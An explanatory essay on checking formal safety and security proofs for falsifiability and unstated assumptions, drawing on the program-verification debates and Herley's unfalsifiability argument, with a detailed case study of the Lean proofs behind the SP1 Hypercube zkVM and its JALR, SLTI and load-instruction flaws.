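# How to check a formal safety proof for falsifiability and state what it does not guarantee

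## What a safety proof says and what could show it wrong

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish how a computer system behaves. Unlike testing, which runs a program on only some of its inputs, verification describes the program as a mathematical object and proves a statement about all of them. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, in 1948, and John von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct by a method that Floyd generalized in 1967. Verification belongs to a wider family of techniques called formal methods, which Chong, Guttman, Datta and colleagues (2016), in *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security*, describe as reasoning from logical or mathematical specifications of what computing devices and processes do. Verifiers have since proved statements about large programs,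 and Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, list proofs about operating-system kernels, browsers, messaging programs and the software that encrypts web traffic.

A safety proof is a formal proof that some harmful thing does not happen in a mathematical description of a system. The people who rely on the proof want to know about a machine running in a particular place, and they need observation as well as proof to apply the conclusion to that machine.

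### The vocabulary, with a lift

A passenger lift is enough to introduce the terms. Its owner wants the car never to travel with the door open.

The *model* is the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that the proof is about. For the lift, it might include whether the motor is on and whether the door is open at each moment, along with the rules for how these change. The controller may start the motor when the door sensor reads "closed", and may stop it at any time. The door may open or close unless a lock holds it. This model leaves out passengers, the cable and dust.

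The *specification* is the formal statement of how the system should behave. Here, its only requirement is that the door is closed whenever the motor is on.

An *assumption* is anything that must be true for the claim about the real lift to follow, whether or not anybody wrote it down. This proof needs two: the sensor reads "closed" only when the door is closed, and the lock holds the door shut while the motor runs.

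The lift begins with the motor off, so the specification holds at the start. Only two events could break it. First, the motor could start while the door is open, but the controller waits for the sensor to read "closed", and by assumption the sensor gives that reading only when the door is closed. Second, the door could open while the motor runs, but the lock prevents this. Since no step leads from a state that meets the specification to one that violates it, the specification holds at every later moment.

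The *theorem* is the exact statement that this argument proves, including all its conditions. Here, the theorem is that if the lift behaves as the model describes, and the sensor and lock work as assumed, then the motor never runs with the door open. Nobody has proved the claim without those conditions.

Formal proofs about real software are far too long to follow by eye, so verifiers use a *proof checker*, a program that verifies each step. The checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the proof's assumptions, but it doesn't check whether those assumptions are true.

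The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the result to hold but that nobody has proved. For the lift, it includes the processor, the proof checker, and the compiler that translates the controller's source code into machine instructions. *How can you trust formally verified software?*, a 2017 talk from the chip designer Arm, rightly includes specifications too, because a program proved to meet a mistaken specification will do the wrong thing.

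A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The lift's safety case would be the file that the owner shows to the building inspector. It might contain the theorem, along with the sensor's test records, the maintenance contract, the load limit, and the reasoning that connects these to the conclusion that people may ride in the car.

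### From the theorem to the machine

Safety theorems share a general form. Write M for the statement that the system behaves as the model describes, A for the assumptions and P for the property in the specification. The theorem is then

M and A imply P.

Geometry works the same way. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot cite the philosopher A. J. Ayer's point that, in a geometry, whatever fits the definitions also satisfies the theorems. Whether any physical thing fits the definitions is an empirical question outside the geometry.

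The *real-world claim* is that the deployed system will behave as described in the theorem, and so keep people from harm. This claim depends on three things that the theorem does not provide.

| What must also be true | In the lift | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| The system matches M | The installed controller has no commands beyond those in the model | An engineer finds a service key that starts the motor without reading the sensor |
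| A is true where the system runs | The sensor in this shaft reads "closed" only for a closed door | The sensor reads "closed" while the door stands ajar |
| P captures the harm that people care about | A car whose motor is off stands still | A worn brake lets the car drift past an open door with the motor off |

Each of these takes more judgement than the table suggests. Whether a model matches its system depends on the property in question, as Murray and van Oorschot illustrate with a proof by Khakpour and colleagues about ARM processors. Under the proof's isolation theorem, one program cannot get information from another through ordinary instructions. The model covers the processor's registers, its memory and a few other pieces of state. It has no clock, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who can measure how long things take. A smaller mismatch is that ARM's reference manual leaves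 the results of certain instructions "UNKNOWN", which permits them to vary from one moment to the next, whereas the model represents each result by one fixed value. Murray and van Oorschot think this probably doesn't undermine the isolation result. But one could almost certainly use the same model to prove that a given instruction returns the same unknown value every time, and that proof would not be reliable evidence about a real chip.

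Murray and van Oorschot sort a proof's assumptions by whether anyone can make them true. An operator can enforce some through configuration, such as by switching off a feature that the proof does not cover. Others concern what an attacker can do, which the operator cannot control. A third group concerns the hardware and its surroundings, such as the assumption that a memory chip performs to its specification. They see a moral hazard in the assumptions about attackers, because a verifier who is stuck can always complete the proof by assuming a weaker attacker.

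Experts and the public most easily misunderstand each other over the choice of P. Murray and van Oorschot give three possible meanings of "secure": the system withstands the attacks people actually carry out over a fixed period; it withstands all possible attacks; or it withstands all attacks by someone with specified powers of computation and observation. Security proofs use the third meaning, but non-experts who hear "proved secure" tend to understand the second. Only the first describes something an observer can watch from beginning to end, because it covers a fixed period.

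### Why an accident leaves the theorem standing

Suppose the lift does move with its door open and someone is hurt. This one accident is enough to refute the claim about the real lift. It cannot refute a valid theorem, because the theorem covers only what follows *if* M and A hold. The accident does imply that at least one of these is true: the system did not match M, A was false in that shaft, P was the wrong property, or the proof checker accepted a bad proof, in which case there never was a theorem.

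Several accidents of this sort have occurred in computer security. In a row-hammer attack, the attacker accesses one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. In nearly every formal model of a computer, a memory cell changes only when the program writes to it. Murray and van Oorschot point out that a successful row-hammer attack on a verified system does not invalidate the deduction about the model, but it does matter for the security of the machine.

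Their other example is a two-line fragment of C. The code checks that an index *i* is smaller than the length of an array, and reads element *i* only if it is. Someone might claim that on a modern processor this code can alter only those parts of the cache (the processor's small, fast memory) that hold the variables it mentions. One could build a model of the cache and prove the claim for that model. In January 2018 researchers published the Spectre attack, which exploits the way modern processors guess the result of a check and run the code that follows before the result is known. A processor that guesses wrongly may read past the end of the array, and the read leaves a trace in the cache even after the processor discards the result. A verifier can add this behaviour to the model and prove a better theorem. Murray and van Oorschot add that there is no guarantee that some other exotic feature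 missing from the model won't appear next year.

SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Cryptographers had proved a variant of it secure, but researchers then found a successful attack. They sent small pieces of ciphertext to the receiving machine and used differences in its error reports to recover a little of the hidden text each time. According to Herley and van Oorschot, the attackers explained that the security model had not allowed for the different ways in which real implementations fail. The attack disproved the claim that this variant of SSH is secure without disproving the theorem.

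Herley and van Oorschot call it "a common error" to speak of mathematical guarantees as if they were properties of real systems. They trace the error to blurring a long-settled distinction in the philosophy of science between deductive and inductive statements. A deductive statement follows with certainty from its premises but establishes nothing about the world, while an inductive statement generalises from observation, so a later observation can always overturn it. The phrase "provable security" mixes the two, because "provable" is a deductive term and "security" refers to whether real systems resist break-ins. Herley and van Oorschot also reject the defence that everyone in the field understands the shorthand, citing a 1987 warning about implicit assumptions "which everybody knows about", even when people disagree on what those assumptions are.

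The proof is still useful because a guarantee, in their words, "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". An investigator of the lift accident can check the service key, the sensor and the brake before suspecting the controller's logic. Murray and van Oorschot add that even an unfinished proof helps, because attempting it forces people to examine every part of the design, and they often find flaws on the way. They are less happy about how proofs are presented to the public, and write that lists of assumptions may work like the fine print in an insurance policy, which the customer discovers after a loss.

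### The quarrel over program verification

These distinctions owe much to two attacks on program verification published in *Communications of the ACM*. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem, and argues that a written proof settles very little. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, published contradictory results about the same object, exchanged proofs, and could find no error in either. The paper argues that confidence comes later, as colleagues listen to the proof, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it, and use it in their own work. Over the years, bad theorems drop out.

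Proofs about programs are long, dull and nearly unreadable, and people don't share them with colleagues. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a reader must believe a verification blindly or not at all, and so program verification "is bound to fail". They also objected that real specifications are complex and that programs never stop changing. They predicted that an automatic verifier, if anyone built one, would never return the word "verified" for a real program of any significant size.

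According to an introduction to a reprint of De Millo and colleagues' paper, philosophers objected that the social side of proof is beside the point, because enough propaganda and prejudice can convince people of almost anything in the right circumstances. The introduction answers that mathematicians reach conviction by highly evolved procedures that leave little room for whim. That seems right about mathematics, but it does not show that only those procedures could work. In *Fetzer*, a mailing-list post written forty years after the paper, Ladkin (2019) finds its account of the difference between mathematicians' proofs and verifications pretty accurate, and recalls that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport made a similar observation about five years after the paper but drew a different conclusion.

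Machine checking has since answered part of the objection. If a small program verifies every step, no one has to read the steps, so tedium is no longer a source of error. The prediction about real programs has also held up poorly. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, reports that verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, though people, not an automatic verifier, wrote that proof with a machine's help.

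But a proof checker cannot establish whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Readers have to judge that, and the reading is hard. According to Murray and van Oorschot, Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a reader who had spent ten years writing statistical software made a related point. He agreed with the attack, could not recall one occasion when a proof of correctness would have helped him, and divided software errors into mistakes in the program and mistakes in the specification. A proof that a program meets its specification addresses only the first kind. The complaint about change also still partly holds, since changing one line of code can invalidate a large amount of formal reasoning. Whether anything can replace the missing social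 process is still open; Böhme proposes a systematic search for counterexamples.

The second attack came from the philosopher Fetzer (1988), who argued in *Program verification* that the idea of verifying programs rests on an equivocation between algorithms and programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so deduction is suited to proving things about it. A program is a causal model of that structure. When it runs, electrical events occur in a physical machine, and no deduction can guarantee that physical events will take place. He concluded that verification, as a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform, "is not even a theoretical possibility".

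Program verification researchers were furious about Fetzer's article. One letter of reply, *Editorial Process Verification*, denied that the article was serious scholarship and questioned the editorial process that let it be published. Its substantive objection was that Fetzer had invented the position he attacked, because program verification was never meant to provide an absolute guarantee.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the theorem and the real-world claim have separate names. Fetzer was right that no theorem about M establishes that the machine matches M, and his critics were right that a careful verifier doesn't claim otherwise. The remaining question is whether people actually make the claim Fetzer criticized, and some do. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot searched for web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "bug free",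 and Google reported more than 8,300 results. The project's own FAQ, which explains why the proofs don't guarantee any of these things, appeared near the top of the results for the seL4 proofs.

### Herley's argument about what observation can refute

If we accept or reject the real-world claim based on observation, it matters which observations are possible. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) works this out for computer security, and most of the argument also applies to safety.

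Herley begins with the set Y of all things (passwords, say) that will avoid a bad outcome. If a bad outcome occurs, we learn that the password was outside Y. If none has occurred, we still can't conclude that the password is in Y, because a bad outcome could occur later. Herley calls a set *untestable* if no one can ever observe that something belongs to it, so Y is untestable.

A prediction of failure that sets no deadline cannot be refuted. A single break-in would confirm the claim that someone will guess a six-character password for a bank account, but years without one would not refute it, because the break-in could still happen. Herley reports that he used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and a believer in strong passwords can reply that the break-in may still come. If the prediction had been "within five years", those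 fifteen years would have refuted it.

Suppose a protective measure is a rule for choosing passwords, such as using random passwords of more than 40 characters. Let X be the set of passwords that follow the rule and Y the set of secure passwords. "X is sufficient" means that everything in X is also in Y. One password that follows the rule but that an attacker guessed would refute this claim. "X is necessary" means that everything in Y is also in X. Refuting this claim would require showing that some password breaks the rule and is secure, which is impossible because nobody can observe that a password is secure. So only the sufficiency claim can be refuted, even though the same evidence appears to support both.

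In practice, countermeasures accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing any. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account, which is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to others. If this is treated as necessary, a user with 100 accounts and passwords of 40 random bits each must memorise 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

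Observation cannot escape the asymmetry. Herley's answer to whether proof can is that a security proof has to begin with assumptions about the attacker, and that these come in two kinds. Some are about what an attacker *cannot* do, such as "the attacker cannot solve this mathematical problem in any reasonable time". If such an assumption is false, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. Others are about what an attacker *can* do, such as "the attacker can get hold of the file of scrambled passwords". No observation will show that this kind is false, because an attacker who has not taken the file yet might take it tomorrow. Proofs of sufficiency rest on assumptions about what attackers cannot do, and proofs of necessity on assumptions about what they can.

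A proof that "M and A imply P" supports a claim of sufficiency, that if the system is built this way and run under these conditions, the harm will not occur. Claims of this type are worth testing because they can fail, and Herley says explicitly that he has found no hidden defect in formal techniques. But the proof is sometimes accompanied by a stronger claim of necessity, that a system *without* a proof is unsafe or that only formal verification can make such systems safe. By Herley's argument, no evidence could show that claim to be false, and an argument for spending money on verification should not depend on it.

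Turning a claim into a definition also shelters it from evidence. The computer scientist Fred Schneider wrote that a secure system must defend against all possible attacks, including those unknown to the defender. Herley asks in his lecture slides, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, whether this is a definition or a claim. As a definition, it can't be used to determine whether any existing system qualifies, and there is no conceivable way to test it as a claim about systems that people have found to be secure. The same question applies to any sentence that contains the word "safe".

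### A claim that could turn out wrong

Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. In his example, passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well unless the ship sinks, so the claim that lifeboats save lives has to be tested by comparing sinkings rather than all voyages. The conditions also have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because whenever an expected attack doesn't happen, one can say that the attackers were not motivated enough.

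A reader can check in a minute or two whether a safety claim is falsifiable. The claim should name an observation that would refute it, a place and period, and the sentence its author would then withdraw. For the lift, the manufacturer might claim that between 1 January and 31 December, no car in the four lifts of the north wing, running version 3.2 of the controller, will move more than ten centimetres with a door open. If the position log shows one such movement, the manufacturer withdraws the sentence "this controller prevents travel with open doors".

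The observation must be one that a person outside the project could recognise, such as a log entry. "The system behaves unsafely" is too vague, because people could disagree about whether it had happened. Herley and van Oorschot remark that when people find it hard to say what evidence would count against them, the likely cause is a vague claim or an unstated assumption.

The place matters because A can hold in one building and fail in another where salt air corrodes the sensors. The claim does not need a period to be falsifiable, because one occurrence at any time would refute "this never happens" (a warning that the lift *will* fail does need one). A period sets a date when observation can end. If the claim covers one year and nothing refutes it in that time, people can then say that it held for that version in those shafts, but there is no date on which they could say the same of "never".

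Authors tend not to state which sentence they would give up if an accident happened. Without that statement, the manufacturer can explain away any accident. It can reply that the sensor was dirty, that the proof assumed a working sensor, and that the theorem is therefore unaffected, and all of this will be true. This is the general difficulty described by the Duhem-Quine thesis. A prediction depends on many assumptions together, so its failure does not show which of them to drop. An author who names the sentence beforehand has already made that choice. After an accident, the theorem still stands and the sensor is still investigated, but the manufacturer removes "this controller prevents travel with open doors" from its brochure.

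Authors may not volunteer what could show their proofs wrong. Herley and van Oorschot describe a security workshop whose organisers tried for three years to make contributors state their hypotheses explicitly. The effort had almost no effect, because rejecting papers without explicit hypotheses would have left the workshop with no papers.

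## Reading the theorem instead of the announcement

A proof checker rejects any step that relies on an unstated hypothesis, so the hypotheses of a formal proof are written in its source files. Most people who rely on the proof read a blog post about it instead of opening those files.

A reader can find out what somebody has proved in five steps:

1. Find the theorem in the source files, with every definition it uses.
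2. Translate it into plain words, line by line.
3. List its axioms (statements that the proof checker accepts without proof) and its hypotheses (the conditions written into that one theorem).
4. Put the translation beside each public claim and mark the differences.
5. Count how many of the claimed parts have a complete theorem about the right thing.

The first two steps are harder than they sound. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the proof checker Lean, contains a short definition named after Fermat's Last Theorem. The definition states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. This is false because the variables range over Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the definition anyway, because a definition can express a false statement. Only an attempt to prove the statement would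 fail.

Sometimes the expected theorem isn't in the files. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, and Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results.

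### SP1 Hypercube and its announcement

SP1 Hypercube, made by the company Succinct, is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). It runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the output is right, so that other people can check the proof instead of running the program again. We call this proof a certificate to distinguish it from the Lean proofs about SP1 itself. The *prover* is the software that produces the certificate, and the *verifier* is the software that checks it.

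The prover records a run as tables of numbers, with one row for each executed instruction. SP1 divides the instructions among "chips", each with its own table and its own set of equations, called constraints, that every row must satisfy. If the constraints for addition allowed a row in which 2 + 2 = 5, a dishonest prover could obtain a valid certificate for a false result, and blockchains use these certificates to decide who owns what.

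Programs for SP1 use the instructions of RISC-V, an open standard for processors. RISC-V has an official machine-readable specification, written in a language called Sail, which can serve as the reference for what each instruction should do.

Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* (9 October 2025) announced that the company and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify "the correctness of the entire core" of SP1 Hypercube against the Sail specification. The post listed 62 instructions: 41 for arithmetic and logic, 10 mostly for jumps and branches, and 11 for reading and writing memory. The Ethereum Foundation, which had helped fund the work, published an audit in May 2026. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) went through the Lean files and found complete, correct theorems for 51 of the 62 instructions.

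### The ADD theorem in plain words

ADD puts the sum of two registers (the processor's small internal stores) into a third. Its theorem is short enough to translate in full, and the right-hand column of this table, read from top to bottom, is the English translation.

| In Lean | In plain words |
|---|---|
| `Main : Vector (Fin KB) 34` | Take any row of 34 numbers from the ADD table, |
| `s : SailState` | and any state *s* of the reference RISC-V machine. |
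| `(constraints Main).allHold` | Suppose that the row satisfies all of SP1's constraints for ADD, |
| `Main[33] = 1` | that it records a real instruction and is not padding, |
| `(constraints Main).initialState s` | and that the inputs written in the row agree with *s*. |
| `(spec_add …).run s = (sp1_add Main).run s` | Then carrying out ADD by the RISC-V specification, starting from *s*, gives the same state as making the changes recorded in the row. |

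Padding exists because SP1 fills each table up to a length that is a power of two, and the filler rows describe nothing.

Suppose the two registers hold 7 and 5, and the ADD instruction is at address 100. By the theorem, any row for this step that satisfies the constraints must record 12 as the result and 104 as the address of the next instruction, so a dishonest prover cannot satisfy them with a row that records 13 as the result. This is a strong guarantee because there are far too many possible rows to test them all.

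### What the theorems take for granted

The Lean files declare four axioms. One turns off a channel between a simulated machine and its host, which SP1 doesn't need. Two more assert that RISC-V's memory protection never blocks an access. Gunton explains that the standard prescribes this for a machine like SP1, which always runs in the most privileged mode and never sets up memory protection. The provers asserted this instead of proving it only because the relevant function contains a loop too long for Lean to evaluate.

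The remaining axiom fixes SP1's own memory-protection feature as switched off. When the feature is on, the constraints no longer force the prover to show that each executed instruction comes from the loaded program. The theorems therefore do not cover runs that use the feature, and an operator who wants to rely on them has to leave it off.

Every theorem also has the three hypotheses in the ADD theorem. Some of the other hypotheses are bookkeeping. Theorems about jumps and memory require that every register contain some value. When one chip handles several instructions, a hypothesis specifies which one the theorem covers. The theorem for ADDW, a 32-bit addition, assumes that the prover has looked the instruction up in the program, which already follows from the other conditions.

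The theorems for loads and stores make further assumptions. They fix seven settings of the reference machine, including that memory starts at address zero and fills the whole 64-bit range. These settings match how SP1 works, but nobody derived them from the constraints. The theorems also assume that the target address fits in memory and, for stores wider than one byte, that it is a multiple of the width. One of the provers left a comment beside this last condition noting that it should eventually come from another part of the system.

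It is useful to ask whether any input can make a hypothesis false. A hypothesis that holds for every possible input does not restrict the theorem. Otherwise, the theorem does not cover the inputs that violate the hypothesis, and someone has to find out by other means what the system does with them. For the JALR instruction, the prover turned out to crash on such an input.

### The JALR bug

JALR, "jump and link register", makes a program continue at an address computed from a register. According to RISC-V's *jalr* (2024), the processor adds an offset to the register and then clears the lowest bit of the sum, which turns an odd address into the even one just below it. SP1's constraints use the sum as the next address without clearing that bit, and require it to be a multiple of four.

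Suppose the register holds 1000 and the offset is 5. The sum is 1005, a RISC-V processor clears the lowest bit, and the program continues at 1004. In SP1 the next address would be 1005, which is not a multiple of four, so no row can satisfy the constraints and the prover cannot produce a certificate, even though the program is legal.

The JALR theorem did not reveal this because it assumes that the plain sum is a multiple of four. The lowest bit is then already zero, so clearing it changes nothing. The theorem thus compares SP1 with the standard only on inputs where the missing step makes no difference. The theorem is true and its proof is valid, so checking the proof again would not have exposed the missing step.

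An ordinary test exposed the bug. The RISC-V community maintains a set of certification tests, small programs that contain expected results computed in advance from the Sail model. SP1 version 6.0.2 passed 62 of 64. One failure was FENCE, which SP1 has never implemented and which was not among the 62 instructions in the announcement. The other was JALR. Gunton then found the same omission in SP1's constraints, in the code that fills in the rows, and in the code that executes programs. Because all three agreed, finding the bug required comparing them with a reference from outside the project.

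The damage was probably small, because compilers almost never produce a jump whose sum is odd. Gunton notes, though, that someone could use one to stall a service that depends on the prover. Succinct acknowledged the report promptly and fixed the bug in version 6.1.0.

The provers had written beside the hypothesis that they could prove it from the constraints in a newer version of SP1. They may well have been right, because the constraints that Gunton quotes already reject every row whose sum is not a multiple of four. But if they had proved it, the hypothesis would have disappeared from the theorem, and the bug would have been harder to notice. The theorem would have looked unconditional, and SP1 would still have crashed on 1005.

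### Accepting only correct runs, or accepting all of them

This is possible because the theorem concerns only rows that SP1 accepts. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, a tool for testing zkVMs, distinguish two kinds of bug. A zkVM with a soundness bug accepts an invalid execution, and one with a completeness bug rejects a valid execution. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) defines both against a reference RISC-V machine. Write *w* for the values that the prover fills in. Then, in slightly simplified form:

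- **Soundness:** for every *w*, if the constraints accept *w*, then *w* describes the computation that the reference machine performs.
- **Completeness:** for every valid execution, there is at least one *w* that the constraints accept.

Neither implies the other. Constraints that no row could satisfy would be sound, since they would never accept anything false, but they would also be useless.

All the theorems in SP1's Lean files, including the one for ADD, are soundness theorems. The JALR bug is a completeness bug, so these theorems don't cover it, and Gunton says it is not a gap in the Lean work as scoped. Proving completeness would have required reasoning about the code that fills in the rows, which the Lean work did not include.

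The public descriptions were less careful. Succinct's announcement used "correctness", which most readers will take to include both properties, though later in the post it described the actual result, that if the constraints hold, SP1 and the specification have the same effect. The README of the proof repository, *SP1 Lean*, was more misleading. It lists two things as proved for each instruction, that the constraints can be satisfied whenever the instruction executes correctly and that they are sound. But the ADD theorem it then displays establishes only soundness.

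The property a reader needs depends on the harm they fear. Someone who could lose money to a forged certificate needs soundness. People who depend on a network that stops whenever the prover fails also need completeness.

### One step, or a whole run

Each of these theorems covers a single row, but running a program takes many rows. Suppose one row writes 12 to a register and a later row reads that register. The theorem for the later row applies only if the row's inputs match the machine's state at that moment. If a dishonest prover could make the later row read 99 instead, both rows might satisfy their own constraints even though the run as a whole was wrong.

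SP1 relies on other mechanisms to prevent this. A "lookup bus" connects rows in different tables, and another mechanism checks that each read from memory returns the value last written. Succinct said in its announcement that the proofs assumed the bus and the underlying proving system were correct, and that it had not yet proved anything about memory consistency. Readers who finished the post could therefore tell that no theorem covered a whole run.

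Two later flaws were in the part that Succinct had declared as assumed. SP1 combines many certificates into one by running a verifier inside another proof. OSV's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that this inner verifier used two descriptions of a table's shape and never checked that they matched. A malicious prover could therefore make it accept a certificate that the ordinary verifier would reject. Nobody demonstrated a forgery of an arbitrary result, but the entry rates the flaw as high severity. Version 6.1.0, which also repaired JALR, fixed the flaw.

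The ordinary verifier had a flaw too. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports an advisory that Succinct published on 11 October 2026. In versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0, a prover could declare dimensions for a block of data that did not match the amount of data stored, which might have let an invalid computation pass verification. These were soundness flaws in a system whose developers had advertised soundness proofs, but they did not contradict any of the row theorems.

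Developers can prove more than one step. Axiom, the company behind the competing zkVM OpenVM, says its Lean proofs for 45 instructions also cover execution and memory consistency. Readers can check that claim by reading the theorems.

### An audit with a language model

After the JALR bug was discovered, Alex Hicks audited the remaining theorems with an AI agent based on a large language model. He gave the agent the bug as an example of what to look for and asked it to list every declaration in the Lean files, write out the goal and assumptions of each one, and judge whether they were reasonable under the RISC-V specification.

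The agent found two kinds of error that, in Gunton's view, manual review of the hypothesis lists alone would not have caught. One appeared in the theorem for SLTI, an instruction that compares a register with a constant and records whether the register is smaller. One of the theorem's hypotheses required column 31 of the row to be 0, and another required it to be 1. No row can satisfy both, and anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the theorem even though it applied to no row.

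The cause was a declaration that somebody had mistakenly copied from the section on SLTU, a similar instruction. It stood fifty lines above the hypothesis that belonged to SLTI, and Lean automatically adds such declarations to the theorems below them. A person reading the text of the theorem would have seen only one of the two conditions, while the complete statement contains both. This is a good reason to do the first step of the procedure on the statement that Lean prints rather than on the text in the file. Once the team had corrected the mistake, the intended theorem was easy to prove. SP1 had always handled SLTI properly, and nobody could have exploited the error.

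The other kind of error was in the definitions. LH reads two bytes from memory and LW reads four, but in both files the provers had defined the expected behaviour as reading one byte, apparently by reusing the definition for the one-byte load. The unsigned versions, LHU and LWU, had the same mistake. The error was in the behaviour the theorem compared SP1 with, not in a hypothesis, so a reader would have found it only by looking up the definition of the name in the conclusion.

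The proofs for these four instructions were also unfinished, which may be why the mistake survived. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning. If SP1 does read two bytes for LH, then the claim that it behaves like a one-byte read is false for many values in memory, and anyone who tried to finish the proof would presumably have got stuck and found the mistake in the theorem statement.

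A person can quickly confirm the agent's findings: a column that must be both 0 and 1, and a width of 1 where the standard requires 2 or 4. The procedure is therefore worth copying even for people who don't trust a language model's judgement, since they can rule out a false alarm in a few minutes. The procedure doesn't rule out errors that the agent missed.

### Counting what is left

Eleven of the 62 instructions dropped out.

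| Instruction | What it does | Why it does not count |
|---|---|---|
| LUI, AUIPC | Build large constants and addresses | No theorem |
| LD | Reads eight bytes | No theorem |
| LB, LBU | Read one byte | Unfinished proof |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | Read two or four bytes | Unfinished proof and wrong specification |
| SLTI | Compares a register with a constant | Contradictory hypotheses |
| JALR | Jumps to a computed address | A hypothesis excludes valid inputs |

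That leaves 40 of the 41 arithmetic and logic instructions, 7 of the 10 control-flow instructions, and 4 of the 11 memory instructions, all four of them stores. The project had extracted the constraints for LUI, AUIPC and LD into Lean, so someone glancing at the directory would have seen the files and might have assumed the work was done.

The total depends on the counting rule, which whoever is counting should state first. JALR has a finished proof of a theorem that is not empty, so someone who checked only that the proofs were complete and about the right behaviour would count 52. Gunton also checks whether each theorem covers every input the standard allows, so he excludes JALR and gets 51. His rule better suits Succinct's claim, which made no exception for odd sums.

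Fifty-one of 62 is 82 per cent, but that figure doesn't measure how much of what SP1 does was proved. None of the seven load instructions had a complete proof, and almost every real program reads memory, so nearly all of them had at least some steps that no theorem covered.

On 19 February 2026, in *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*, Succinct advertised "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints" and said that it had mathematically verified all 62 instructions. It repeated none of the caveats from October. The claim had become stronger, but when Gunton examined the proof repository in May, its latest change dated from the day of the original announcement. Anyone comparing a theorem with its announcement should therefore collect every later announcement too, since later ones may omit the original caveats.

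### Recommendations and repair

Gunton credits Succinct with stating many of its assumptions openly, but he also finds significant misleading statements in the announcement. He attributes them partly to simplification for a general audience and partly to real errors in the verification.

He suggests that verifiers gather their results into a few large theorems, because it is hard to work out from dozens of small ones what holds for the whole system. A single theorem covering all 62 instructions would have made the missing ones obvious, since nobody could have finished its proof without covering them or leaving a visible `sorry`. He also wants verifiers to publish the exact versions of everything they used. SP1's proof repository did not record which version of SP1 the constraints came from or which revision of the RISC-V standard they had to meet, so a reader could not tell which product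 the theorems were about. He wants the project to extract the constraints and rebuild the proofs after every relevant change to the code. He also asks that public claims be tested, and reviewed by an AI and by people who did not write the proofs, before anyone makes them.

Succinct has since rebuilt the proofs on a different framework. *sp1-clean-native* (2026), an entry in the Lean package index Reservoir, dates the new version to 26 June 2026, five weeks after the audit. According to its README, also titled *SP1 Lean*, the soundness proofs are now complete for every RISC-V chip, including those for JALR, LUI, AUIPC and the loads, and use only Lean's standard axioms. The project has also begun to prove completeness, but five proofs are still open, four of them for the multiplication, division and shift chips. The new version adds proofs that the constraints in Lean are the ones SP1's own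 code produces.

The new README is more exact than the old one. It separates soundness from completeness, lists the gaps, and states that the project does not yet have an end-to-end proof of the zkVM. But it is still the developers' own account, and taking their word for it would repeat the mistake readers made in October 2025. For instance, the four old axioms may have become unnecessary or may have turned into hypotheses of the new theorems, and readers can tell which only by carrying out the third step of the procedure. The README also still doesn't name the SP1 release from which the developers extracted the constraints.

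## Listing the assumptions

Lean required the people who verified SP1 to state every hypothesis their proofs used, including the one that hid the JALR bug. Somebody still has to collect by hand the assumptions that no proof checker requires anyone to state, such as that a memory chip keeps its contents or that a mechanic installs the right version of the software.

### Facts about the world and demands on the machine

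*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the control software for a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The zoo requires that nobody enters without paying and that the machine never keeps out a visitor who has paid. The software can't detect a visitor entering. It receives a signal when somebody inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can send signals that lock and unlock the barrier.

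Write R for the requirement, S for the specification of the software, and E for the properties that the environment has regardless of what the software does. The formula is then

E, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from E and S together. A proof about software usually shows only that the program meets S. To get from there to R, people also need E, which consists of assumptions.

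At the zoo, E contains three facts about the turnstile:

- Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push.
- Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked.
- At least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push.

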